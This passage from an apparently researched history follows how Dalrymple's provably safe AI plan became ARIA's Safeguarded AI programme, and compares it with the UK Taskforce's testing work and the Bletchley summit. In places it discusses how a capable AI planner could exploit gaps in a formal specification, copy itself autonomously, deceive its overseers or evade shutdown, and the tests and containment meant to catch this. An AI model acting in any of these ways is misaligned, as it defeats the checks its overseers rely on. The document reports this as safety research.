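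Dalrymple accepted that his planner would be the part with "enough AGI" in it, but said that formal specifications would point it at the right goal and model-checking would confirm the result. He also accepted that he was avoiding the central problem, if that meant building a system to which humanity could happily defer forever. He called the plan a compromise, made because time was short and theory had not advanced far enough. He then gave GPT-3.5 some of Soares's past criticism and had it respond as Soares, and the reply it generated included the words "excited to see how it develops".

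One commenter, who had discussed the plan with Dalrymple, used the smaller example of proving that an AI will put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and have no other large effect. The commenter wrote that finding a policy that satisfies the theorem is "essentially the task of building and aligning an AGI", and that anything able to find one is also "putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". A clever enough search may find a policy that meets the letter of the theorem by exploiting an oversight. The commenter still thought such a theorem would be worth having, but wanted to see a toy version first and said Dalrymple agreed that one should be possible.

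A proof addresses part of this worry, because it can be valid even if the AI that finds the policy doesn't share human values. But a stronger planner needs a better model and specification, because it will probably find gaps that a weaker one might miss. Somebody also has to contain the planner while it searches, since the proof only covers the policy it produces.

Another objection was that people are bad at judging formal statements, even ones only a few hundred lines long, and so could not tell whether a specification was good. Dalrymple pointed to Google's code, which runs to several billion lines. He said that at least three people had reviewed each line and that the code was highly reliable. This suggests that people can review work on that scale, but Google can fix its mistakes after release.

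The computer scientist Stuart Russell had long argued for "provably beneficial" AI. Dalrymple had been among those who raised the most basic objection, that no proof about a model can establish anything about the real world. By the end of 2022 he had come to agree with Russell that good enough models were plausible, though probably only if they allowed for Knightian uncertainty.

Kolly and Segerie worried more about practicalities. The big AI companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year. The plan also needed AI so capable that it might already be able to improve itself, which would make it dangerous before the safeguards were ready. They concluded that "This plan is crazy", but that the problem was crazily difficult too. They quoted Soares, who was sceptical of the technical side but credited Dalrymple with a plan that might be feasible if the technical side worked.

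A later reviewer of their post doubted that anyone could use the method to run a provably safe robot factory, which the reviewer saw as roughly the minimum a useful AI should manage. Dalrymple himself gave the plan about a 30% chance of working in time, close to the success rate Cummings had told MPs to expect from the new agency.

### How ARIA chose its first programme directors

ARIA opened its call for programme directors in February 2023 and held a finalist day in May, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2023-24* (2024). On 11 September, in *Introducing our Programme Directors* (2023), it named the eight people it had chosen. The first question on the application form was what people would do if they could direct up to £50 million towards "a bold and focused scientific/technical step-change in human progress". Nearly 400 people applied, and ARIA spent more than 80 hours reviewing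 the applications and 66 hours on interviews.

If ARIA's figure of 80 hours was the total time of all its reviewers, they spent an average of 12 minutes on each of the 400 applications. One of the two people who wrote the April 2023 explanation later recalled skimming Dalrymple's original post for 15 minutes and thinking "There's no way this is going to work", before deciding on further thought that there was something important in it. So the first sift can hardly have tested his mathematics. The interviews may have done so, but ARIA did not say in its announcement how many people it interviewed, or who the reviewers and interviewers were. Ilan Gur, as chief executive, presumably had a large say in the choice.

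ARIA did not describe the finalist day for its first group of directors. For the second group, ARIA (2025) used short talks and group exercises to see how the candidates thought and worked together. If the first day was similar, Dalrymple had to make his case in a few minutes to people from very different fields.

Dalrymple must have applied between February and May 2023, unless ARIA made an exception for him. His start date is less certain, because ARIA's announcement gave a starting month for each of the other seven directors but not for him. In ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2023), dated 8 September, a note beside some of his outside roles says they might change once his contract began, so it had not begun by then. According to the annual report, the whole group joined in October. When he handed over the programme in 2026, ARIA said he had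 led it for almost three years, which seems to be rounded up generously.

### Open competition or personal connection?

In the register, Dalrymple listed consulting work for Protocol Labs and for Survival and Flourishing, a company that helps distribute grants for reducing threats to humanity. He was also an unpaid adviser to the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, was vice-chair of the Taskforce's expert advisory board. The timing does not fit well with the idea that the Taskforce got him the ARIA job, because ARIA held its finalist day in May and the government did not name the Taskforce's chair until 18 June. ARIA's interest in Dalrymple could just as easily have helped him into the Taskforce.

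Dalrymple's writing that spring doesn't suggest that he had already secured a government job, either. Kolly and Segerie published their explanation on 19 April, between ARIA's call and its finalist day, and Dalrymple wrote much of the annex. His roadmap there started with academic experiments in the third quarter of 2023 and moved on to projects inside AI companies by the end of the year. The companies would make formal commitments in late 2024 or 2025, and an international consortium would take over by 2029. He noted that this would require introductions to the companies' chief executives. He didn't mention ARIA, but he may have been keeping a live application private, as most people would.

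The open competition is probably enough to explain Dalrymple's selection. The £50 million question favoured people who already had a large and specific plan, and Dalrymple had one with dates. His background in science and start-ups also suited an agency whose chief executive had helped scientists found companies and whose chair invested in them. The other directors included a plant biologist, an electrochemist and an expert on insect vision. In an article for the higher education site Wonkhe, James Coe quoted ARIA's Pippy James describing them as people "who probably ordinarily would never hang out together". Such a group seems more likely to have come from a wide search than from a circle of friends.

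The two explanations can both be true, since people often hear about a job from a friend and then win it fairly. One of ARIA's contractors provided headhunting among other recruitment services, but it is unclear from the annual report whether this included headhunting programme directors. In its written accounts of Dalrymple's appointment and departure, ARIA does not name anyone who encouraged him to apply.

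His application, the reviewers' notes and any references might settle the question, but ARIA doesn't have to release them. They would also show whether other applicants had proposed AI safety work and been turned down, and might show whether anyone at ARIA had raised Soares's objection with him.

The evidence that Dalrymple brought the idea with him to ARIA is much stronger. In March 2024 he added a note to the top of his original post, saying that his ARIA programme thesis had largely replaced the post and that he still considered Safeguarded AI to be an open agency architecture.

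At first, ARIA gave safe AI little publicity. Its September announcement gave four examples of areas that the new directors wanted to explore: efficient AI hardware, non-invasive treatment of neuropsychiatric conditions, programmable plants, and optics for tracking disease and threats to ocean life. Safe AI was not among them, although the government's AI safety summit was only seven weeks away. The omission may mean little, because the examples matched the interests of only five of the eight directors, and ARIA also left out robotics and weather management. But it would be odd if ARIA had hired Dalrymple to please ministers. ARIA's update for the last three months of 2023 put "certifying the safety of advanced AI systems" first among its examples.

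## What the Frontier AI Taskforce took up and what it left out

While ARIA was choosing its first programme directors in the spring of 2023, ministers were setting up a separate team to deal with the most advanced AI models. Ian Hogarth, who became its chair that June, had written in April that AI should have to be "provably safe" before anyone could sell it. The team he built tested models, but its published plans up to early 2024 contained no work on proofs.

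### How the worry reached ministers

The UK government published its *National AI Strategy* in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In its section on risk, safety and long-term development, ministers committed to taking seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's and goals that conflict with ours. They asked the Office for AI, a policy unit, to coordinate an assessment of long-term risks across departments. This work included finding out how much technical expertise the government had. It probably had very little, since Hogarth found only one frontier AI researcher at DSIT when he arrived 21 months later.

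Phillips (2023) recalled in *Mind games* that when he worked in Downing Street, as one of the outsiders Cummings recruited, his team often spoke to researchers at AI companies. These researchers believed they were much closer to superintelligence than anyone was saying in public, and some were frightened of what they were building.

James Phillips argued for British leadership on AI in a March 2023 essay, and in June he and three co-authors published a much longer policy proposal, *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023). They wrote it as a joint report by Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, the former Conservative leader. An extract posted online as *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work* describes the report's main safety proposal, a national laboratory with the placeholder name Sentinel.

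Sentinel would test advanced models, work out how they reached their answers and develop ways to contain them. It would have a physical site secure enough to keep dangerous models from leaking. It would also fund work on alternatives to large language models, in the hope of inventing algorithms that were as capable but easier to interpret and control. Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted the laboratory to have freedoms like ARIA's, and gave DeepMind's budget of about £1 billion a year as a guide to the cost of working at the frontier.

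The proposal for new algorithms overlaps with guaranteed safe AI because both would replace opaque systems with ones that people can inspect. But an algorithm can be easy to inspect even if no one has set a limit on the harm it might do. The Sentinel proposal does not require such a limit or a proof.

Hogarth (2023) asked for proof of safety in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay he wrote for the Financial Times after investing in more than 50 AI start-ups. In a thought experiment called "The Island", companies could try to build "God-like AI", his name for a superintelligent machine that learns on its own, inside a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. Trying anywhere else would be illegal. A system could leave the island for commercial use only once it was provably safe. Hogarth cited CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European governments run jointly,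 as a precedent for taking dangerous research away from profit-making companies.

Hogarth did not explain what a proof would consist of, and he may have been using "provably" loosely. One of his examples suggests that he meant more than careful testing. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists calculated that the explosion would almost certainly not set the atmosphere on fire. Hogarth complained that nobody could do the same for a large language model, because the science was not ready. The physicists' calculation was, in effect, a bound on harm derived from a world model.

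Another example, borrowed from Stuart Russell, shows how a guarantee can go wrong. The United Nations asks an AI to make the oceans less acidic and tells it to avoid toxic by-products and harm to fish. The AI designs a catalyst that meets every condition, so a proof that it had met its specification would be valid, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

On research, Hogarth mainly wanted more people working on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that fit human values. An annual survey he co-wrote had found fewer than 100 such researchers at the leading companies in 2021, or 2% of DeepMind's staff and about 7% of OpenAI's. He did not mention formal verification as a field. He also urged governments to question AI companies' leaders under oath and to demand a complete record of the security problems their tests had uncovered. These proposals were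 much closer than his island proposal to what his team went on to do.

The essay appeared less than two weeks before the government announced £100 million for the Taskforce, so it can hardly have been the reason for the money, though it may have helped Hogarth get the job. In April the government presented the Taskforce, which was funded on top of £900 million for computing, as a way of "accelerating the UK's capability" in the technology behind ChatGPT. When Sunak named Hogarth as chair in June, he spoke of leadership in "AI safety and development", according to the government.

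Sunak also heard about the dangers directly from the industry. The New Statesman (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, briefed him in 2023 on whether AI threatened human existence. Such warnings help explain why ministers came to worry about advanced AI, but there is little evidence that anyone told them mathematical proof might be the answer, apart from one sentence in a newspaper essay.

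### The team, its board and its partners

In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce described its mission as building a research team that could evaluate risks from the most capable models. For example, it said that a model good at writing software could make cyberattacks worse, and one good at modelling biology could increase the threat from biological weapons. It argued that somebody neutral had to do the testing, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

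Three of the seven people on the Taskforce's advisory board worked in national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The two AI researchers were Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who later co-wrote the paper that named guaranteed safe AI. The others were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair.

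DSIT's only AI researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April and had three years' experience. Hogarth measured the team's progress by its total years of experience, and by September he reported more than 50. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director and kept his university post. David Krueger, who worked on deep learning and alignment at Cambridge, helped plan the research before the summit in a role that Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* described as consultative.

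Some of the new staff had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft or the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. So someone on the team probably knew Russell's case for provably beneficial AI. Dalrymple advised the team unpaid, but neither he nor his proposal appears in any of the three progress reports that Hogarth published between September 2023 and February 2024.

The Taskforce's first partners were mostly organisations that studied or tested AI models. ARC Evals had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running without human help. Redwood Research and the research institute RAND also joined this work. Two co-founders of the Collective Intelligence Project came on secondment to design tests of social effects, and the Center for AI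 Safety was to help the Taskforce reach other scientists before the summit.

By 30 October the Frontier AI Taskforce had 11 partners and a combined 150 years of experience. Its two newest partners were Apollo Research, which looked for signs that a model might deceive the people in charge of it, and OpenMined, which was building software to let researchers in different governments and organisations work together on AI safety. The Taskforce had also hired Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on the governance of very advanced AI, and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on testing for social harm.

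Hogarth wrote that his hardest task had been persuading leading researchers to join the government, since he could not match industry pay. A job advertisement quoted in Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* asked for excellent knowledge of "training, fine-tuning, scaffolding, prompting, deploying, and/or evaluating" current systems, a requirement that did not fit specialists in mathematical proof.

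### People who knew about formal methods

Heidy Khlaaf of the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits was the Taskforce's clearest link to formal methods. The Taskforce introduced her as a specialist in evaluating, specifying and verifying software for safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill people. She had led the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code.

The Taskforce, however, hired the firm to work on the risks where cybersecurity and frontier AI meet, in a "deep collaboration" that Khlaaf was to lead. This presumably meant studying how far AI models could help attackers, or how attackers might exploit the models. Hogarth did not mention any plan for Khlaaf to prove anything about a model, let alone about its effects on the outside world. In October he listed Trail of Bits as a partner without describing any results, and in February 2024 he did not mention the firm,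 though cyberattacks were by then one of the main subjects of testing.

John McDermid, a professor at York known for his work on safety-critical software, had a smaller part as one of eight outside experts who commented on the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the summit. The government noted that the paper did not represent the reviewers' views.

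In February 2024, Hogarth (2024) announced Geoffrey Irving as a research director in *AI Safety Institute*. Irving had co-led a team at Google Brain that trained neural networks to prove mathematical theorems. Dalrymple needed a similar skill for the proof search in his plan.

Hogarth introduced Irving as best known for debate, a different approach to safety from Dalrymple's, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, in the hope that the truth is easier to defend than a lie. Debate may help people supervise an AI that knows more than they do, but it does not produce a numerical limit on harm. Irving's appointment gave the Institute a leader who could judge Dalrymple's plan in detail, though Hogarth gave no sign that he had hired Irving for that reason.

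### What the published plans contained

The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and kept only part of its original job. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the Institute took on the safety research and evaluations, while DSIT remained responsible for finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI industry. The research team, the chair and the advisory board carried over.

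In its founding paper for the Institute, DSIT conceded that evaluations might not find the full extent of a model's abilities or show that its safeguards worked, and that they were "not sufficient" on their own. The Institute would therefore also do basic research, including on "novel approaches to safer AI systems" that others had neglected. Guaranteed safe AI would have fitted that description well, but DSIT's examples were studies of how training data affects a model's abilities, ways to reduce the filter bubbles that personalised assistants can create, and safer methods for releasing open-source models.

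The founding paper and Hogarth's three progress reports do not mention world models, formal verification of AI systems, quantitative safety guarantees or Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple did not publish his programme thesis for Safeguarded AI until the month of the third report, so its absence means little. The absence of the general idea of provable safety is more informative, because Hogarth had written about it himself, some of his staff must have come across it, and it would clearly have fit in the founding paper.

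Hogarth's own emphasis had shifted. Towards the end of the October report, he quoted a 1955 passage by John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on nuclear weapons and early computers. Von Neumann thought it futile to look for "automatically safe channels" for technological progress, and concluded that "the only safety possible is relative". Hogarth added that the Taskforce should help provide an "empirical foundation" for everyday judgement.

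This is not a rejection of Dalrymple's approach, though it sounds like a retreat from the island. Von Neumann was writing about technology in general, and a guarantee based on a world model is also relative.

The table compares what Hogarth and the Sentinel proposal had asked for with what the Taskforce and the Institute had announced by February 2024.

| Proposal | Who made it | Position by February 2024 |
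|---|---|---|
| Test the most capable models for dangerous abilities | Macon-Cooney and colleagues | The Institute had begun testing leading companies' models before release |
| Require companies to submit to testing | Macon-Cooney and colleagues, as a long-term option | Companies gave access voluntarily |
| Build a secure central laboratory | Hogarth; Macon-Cooney and colleagues | The Institute had priority use of a national supercomputer, and had announced no facility for containing dangerous models |
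| Invent AI that is easier to interpret and control | Macon-Cooney and colleagues | DSIT allowed for new approaches in general terms |
| Require proof of safety before commercial use | Hogarth | Neither body had announced any work on this |

In February 2024 Hogarth wrote that the Institute now wanted to "look beyond evaluations", but the research he promised would still develop more tools for measuring AI systems and their risks. The Institute was testing for misuse, social effects, the ability to act autonomously, and the strength of companies' built-in safeguards. Krueger had by then returned to academic work.

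### Why testing suited the Taskforce

Hogarth had about 19 weeks between his appointment and the Bletchley summit, where his team was to give ten-minute demonstrations of the risks. Testers could start as soon as they had access to a model, and ARC Evals had already shown how to run such tests. Proving a limit on harm would have first required a world model, and nobody knew how to build one for a general-purpose chatbot. Dalrymple aimed to produce a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, by the end of a programme lasting several years. Ministers would have learned nothing from it about the models companies were about to release.

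Testing also used resources that only a government had. Donelan told a House of Lords committee that evaluations touching on national security needed very sensitive knowledge and could get private companies into legal trouble. Taskforce board members who ran GCHQ and advised on national security could help with those evaluations. Research on proofs needs no state secrets, so a university or a funder like ARIA can support it as well as the government can.

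The government's funding terms for the AI Safety Institute also favoured quick results. DSIT promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year until the end of the decade, but only if the Institute could show it still needed the money. One of the Institute's research directors later wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that people in government who use unusual freedom to produce results tend to get more freedom. By early 2024 the Institute had two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations working on evaluations.

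These are good reasons for starting with tests, but they don't fully explain why a body with £100 million announced no work on proofs, when a small research grant would have left plenty of money for testing. Hogarth never wrote that his team had considered the idea and put it aside. They may have discussed it privately and decided it was too far off. Or the question may hardly have come up, because he had recruited people who trained and tested language models for a living and had given them a summit to prepare for.

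### How ARIA described the division of labour

After Safeguarded AI launched, Dalrymple added a section to his programme thesis explaining how the programme fitted with the Institute's work. He called the two efforts "deeply complementary". The Institute did technical work that "very directly informs governance and policy", while ARIA funded fundamental research that might open up new approaches to safety and governance in 3 to 10 years (2027 to 2034).

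Dalrymple's description is accurate about what each body was doing, but it is weaker evidence that they had planned this division of work together. He wrote it after ARIA had committed the money, and he had an interest in showing that his programme did not duplicate the Institute's. The Institute could not have left proofs to ARIA when DSIT set out its plans, because ARIA had not yet published anything on the subject. Once ARIA's programme existed, the Institute had a defensible reason to stay out of this work, because DSIT had told it to concentrate on research that nobody else was doing.

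Dalrymple expected ARIA and the Institute to work together on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants and railways. ARIA planned to help the Institute analyse what a safety case might look like for Safeguarded AI and other guaranteed safe methods. The evidence could include both a proof certificate and the results of tests on the world model the proof relies on.

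## Provable safety at and around the Bletchley Park summit

On 1 and 2 November 2023, ministers, company leaders and researchers from around the world met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. The summit was a chance to interest ministers in provable safety, which was getting more attention than usual because two scientists in the United States had published a manifesto for it eight weeks earlier.

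### The case for proof in 2023

One was Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI. The other was Steve Omohundro, who had written the paper on provably safe autonomous systems that Cummings recommended in 2019. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) began with the point that no machine, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. As in Dalrymple's plan, people could therefore let an AI they don't trust write the proof, as long as they keep control of the proof checker. Here the AI would also write a program, and the proof would show that the program obeys people's rules. Programmers have called software that comes with such a proof "proof-carrying code" since the 1990s.

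Finding the proof is the hard part, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. For a 40-symbol proof in a two-symbol alphabet, there are 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about 1.1 trillion. If an AI can split the problem into two separate 20-symbol proofs, it has only 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ candidates to try, or about 2 million. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to become very good at this kind of search, and it has done so in mathematics.

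They wanted to apply the same approach to hardware. Chips and other dangerous equipment would run only code that came with a valid proof. In their main example, terrorists ask an AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones. Under the scheme, the design program would not produce the virus without a proof that it was safe for people. The DNA synthesis machine would also need a proof before making it, as would the drones before taking off. But a synthesis machine can only check a proof against a rule, and somebody has to write a rule that identifies every dangerous sequence.

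This is close to Dalrymple's plan, but Tegmark and Omohundro were mostly concerned with proofs about programs and devices, whereas Dalrymple wanted proofs about effects on the world. They did ask for formal models of devices, attackers and unacceptable outcomes. One of the open problems they posed was how to prove that the probability of a bad outcome stays below a set limit, which is what Dalrymple's verifier is for. They also expected other AI systems to work out what a neural network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify, so the powerful systems people deployed would generally not be neural networks.

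Tegmark and Omohundro called their approach "the only path to controllable AGI". They based this claim partly on Kurt Gödel's theorem that anything true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have a finite number of states, they reasoned that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may well find.

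The theorem supports less than that. A proof may exist but be too long for anyone to find. A way to break the rule may also exist but take longer than the age of the universe to discover, and most encryption relies on this kind of difficulty. The axioms might also omit a physical effect that an attacker can use, such as the heat a chip gives off. In a comment under *Provably Safe AI*, a LessWrong post about the paper, Omohundro named mathematical proof and the laws of physics as the only two absolute guarantees. Engineers still have to describe the physics of a particular chip correctly.

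Tegmark and Omohundro modelled their policy proposal on drug regulation. A drug company has to prove to a regulator that its product meets safety standards before selling it. AI developers would have to do the same, and the hardware would enforce the rule automatically. The comparison is awkward because drug regulators accept clinical trials as proof. A trial tests a drug on a finite number of people, and Tegmark and Omohundro thought that passing tests was necessary for AI but not enough.

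Tegmark (2023) used the word "provable" more carefully in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk that December with the same title as the LessWrong post. He distinguished a weak sense, persuading a judge, from a strong sense, in which the laws of physics make the harm impossible.

Stuart Russell's public case that year mostly required only the weak sense. In July he testified to a US Senate subcommittee, and his research group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), published his written evidence. According to CHAI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he described his research as asking how people can keep power, forever, over entities that will become more powerful than they are. He proposed requiring developers to show, before release, that a system would not cross certain lines, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers. He hoped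 that provably safe AI would eventually exist and that governments could then require it. He had also argued for proof-carrying code, as Tegmark and Omohundro noted. But a minister could accept his proposed requirement for developers without accepting any of the mathematics.

### Who was at Bletchley

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees for the AI Safety Summit, updated the day before the summit opened, has 46 organisations under "academia and civil society". They include ARIA, although it is a public agency, as well as the Future of Life Institute, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Oxford. MIT, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Omohundro's organisation, Beneficial AI Research, are not listed.

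The government named no individuals on this list, so it doesn't show whether Tegmark, Russell or Dalrymple attended. Tegmark was an obvious person for the Future of Life Institute to send because he was its president. He has that title in the institute's podcast about the September paper, *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023). Russell was the best-known AI safety researcher at Berkeley. It would be surprising if their organisations had sent other people, but the list doesn't rule that out.

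Dalrymple's attendance is harder to guess, because he had joined ARIA's staff only the month before and ARIA could have sent its chief executive instead. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, was already one of two people leading the summit preparations, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*. ARIA's presence is therefore weak evidence that anyone at Bletchley heard about world models.

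Russell had found another way to reach governments. In the weeks before the summit, he, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang gathered scientists from China and the West at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, they hoped to inform talks between governments, and they called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance, advice a government could act on by paying for more tests.

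### What officials wrote beforehand

The UK government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, covers formal verification in a short paragraph. It says these techniques can prove software correct, subject to assumptions, and can prove that some AI systems withstand small changes to their inputs. It cites six technical papers on this, all from 2017 to 2019, but cautions that the changes that matter to people can differ from those that affect a network.

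Suppose a car's neural network has to recognise a stop sign. Engineers can prove that the network's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount. A dusting of snow may change many pixels by more than that, though any driver would still recognise the sign. To prove that the network recognises stop signs in snow, the engineers would first have to define mathematically every snowy picture of a stop sign. The officials concluded that verification would need better ways of specifying which features of an input people consider relevant.

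This is a fair objection to proofs about how a network responds to its inputs. It applies less directly to Dalrymple's plan, in which the safety specification describes harm in the world, not pixels. But a car's world model would still have to include its cameras, and whoever built the model would have to decide how snow affects those cameras, so some of the difficulty would remain as a modelling problem.

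In a separate discussion of specifications, UK government officials wrote that developers generally can't express complex goals completely in code, so they have to teach an AI indirectly, and it learns only an approximation of them. Dalrymple would reply that a guarantee needs only a list of harms to avoid, which is shorter than a full account of what people want. But he had published that argument on an internet forum, and the officials' paragraph on verification does not consider a world model.

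Bengio and John McDermid, the safety-critical software expert from York, were among the eight outsiders who commented on the paper. Either could have suggested the paragraph, but the government didn't publish their comments. The paragraph shows that somebody preparing for the summit knew of formal verification and thought it and its main limitation worth explaining to delegates.

The Government Office for Science, which supports the chief scientific adviser, prepared a companion paper on future risks. It consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. They included Michael Fisher of Manchester, who specialises in verifying autonomous systems, and Haydn Belfield, who with Bostrom had asked MPs in 2020 to have the new agency study formal verification. The acknowledgements do not list Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro or Russell.

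The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) lists technical ways to keep control of future systems: making their decisions easier to understand, aligning them with human values, limiting their access to tools, setting tripwires that shut them down, and stopping them from evading limits or shutdown. Proving systems safe is not on the list, even though at least two of the experts knew the subject well. They may not have raised it, or officials may have thought it too remote. Officials warned that experts disagreed about whether even the listed measures were feasible.

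Two days later, the UK government published a paper on what AI companies could do themselves. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described nine processes, such as evaluating models, protecting them from theft and reporting incidents. It also suggested ten areas of safety research, from interpretability to privacy, but did not include formal verification.

The advice on "risk thresholds" is the closest that paper comes to a guarantee. A company would decide in advance how much risk it would accept, and commit to pausing development or deployment if a model exceeded that level without agreed protections. It could use estimated probabilities and state its criteria for acceptable risk in numbers or words. This resembles the limit in a safety specification, but the company would estimate the risk from tests, forecasts and judgement. The officials thought nobody could yet define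 a set of tests that would detect every identified risk reliably enough.

### What the delegates said

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed that companies building the most powerful AI had a particularly strong responsibility to make it safe, through safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". The last phrase is broad enough to cover almost anything, including a proof of safety. The signatories also wanted governments to develop evaluation metrics and testing tools and pursue further scientific research.

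On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten technology companies discussed testing in more detail. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records their agreement to work together on it. The chairs' summaries of that day's other talks, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (3 November 2023), cover skills, disinformation, elections and the uses of AI in public services, but not provable safety.

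The delegates came closest to the idea of provable safety on the first day, at a closed roundtable on what scientists should do, chaired by Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. Her summary of 1 November, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), opens with the sentence "Current models are not the answer." The group wanted a great deal of research on new architectures "engineered to be safe by design", and thought people working on AI could learn much from safety engineering.

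Dalrymple could have agreed with that suggestion, but so could many people who disagreed with him, including researchers who wanted networks that were easier to interpret and had no interest in proving anything about the world. The group's other suggestions fit his plan less well. It asked for off switches that nobody could remove, whereas he had proposed a time limit set in advance. It wanted the burden of proof to stay with the companies selling AI, but it gave scientists the job of designing "tests to demonstrate safety for policymakers". Such tests would provide proof in Tegmark's weak sense, with a policymaker rather than a judge deciding whether it was enough.

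Several words used that autumn also have technical meanings in guaranteed safe AI, so readers can easily overestimate how much of the idea these documents contain.

| Words | Meaning in the summit documents | Meaning in guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe by design | Build safety into new kinds of model from the start, by whatever method works | Design the system so that a verifier can check it against a world model |
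| Proof | Evidence from tests that satisfies policymakers | A chain of reasoning that a simple program can check |
| Risk threshold | A level of risk, in numbers or words, at which a company must act | An upper limit on the probability of harm, which the verifier must show the system respects |
| Verification | Outsiders confirm that a company is following its own safety policy | A procedure establishes that the system meets its specification |
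| Specifications | What the designers programmed or intended a model to do | A mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable |

McLean's group also thought that, because so much was uncertain, the scientific community should pursue a range of approaches as well as focus on the most important questions. ARIA could have taken this as encouragement, and McLean was well placed to pass it on because the chief scientific adviser sits on ARIA's board. In her public report that evening, however, she emphasised the uncertainty and the need for "epistemic modesty", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*. As the summit's host, the government published all the roundtable summaries and stated that they were not UK policy.

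### The State of the Science report

One project begun at Bletchley, an international review of the evidence on advanced AI, did later address guarantees. The government commissioned the review and asked Bengio, who was already advising the Taskforce, to chair it. Countries at the summit would nominate members of an advisory panel, and the UK would provide the staff.

The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited Bengio's team to summarising existing research and identifying priorities for more. The team would produce no new material and make no recommendations on policy or regulation. Officials in about 30 countries could learn from its report that people were working on formal guarantees, an untested idea, but the report could not recommend requiring them.

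The interim edition came out in May 2024, the same month as the paper that named guaranteed safe AI. Bengio was an author of both, but the interim edition was cautious. It found that no known method gave strong assurances against harm from general-purpose AI, and that it was not yet clear how anyone could obtain quantitative safety guarantees. These findings described the methods available at the time and left open whether such guarantees might be possible later.

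The review's first full edition was published in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*. It reported progress in training models to behave more safely, but still no method that could reliably prevent even plainly unsafe outputs. The second edition, published in February 2026, put much of its emphasis on "defence in depth", which means using several imperfect safeguards together so that one may catch what another misses. Neither edition presented a proof of safety as something the developer of a general-purpose model can obtain.

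That caution was reasonable, because Dalrymple's programme aimed first at narrow systems such as a grid controller, while the reviewers were writing about models that will attempt almost any task. An official who read all three editions would have learned that guarantees were a research ambition and that tests, monitoring and filters were the protections available in the meantime.

### Whether the summit could have brought the idea to ARIA

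Neither the Bletchley summit nor Tegmark and Omohundro's paper can have led ARIA to appoint Dalrymple, because both came too late. ARIA held its finalist day in May 2023, before Sunak announced the summit in June, and it announced the appointment on 11 September, seven weeks before the summit took place. The paper came out only five days before ARIA's announcement. If the idea passed between ARIA and Bletchley at all, it could as easily have gone from Dalrymple to the delegates, through his unpaid work for the Taskforce.

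The summit could still have helped Dalrymple once he was at ARIA. ARIA gave safe AI more publicity at the end of the year than it had in September. A meeting of world leaders on the dangers of AI may have made the subject look more urgent to ARIA's leaders, or easier to defend. But Dalrymple also started work that autumn and published his opportunity space on 23 November, which would explain the change without the summit. A draft written before 1 November would show whether he changed anything after the summit, but ARIA doesn't have to release one.

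## How the proposal was rewritten as a government research programme

Dalrymple joined ARIA in October 2023, and ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in April 2024. In those six months he had to turn a plan for protecting humanity from superintelligent AI into research that a public agency could divide into projects, budget for and evaluate. ARIA set its programme directors a sequence of steps for doing this and published documents at most stages.

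### From an opportunity space to a budget

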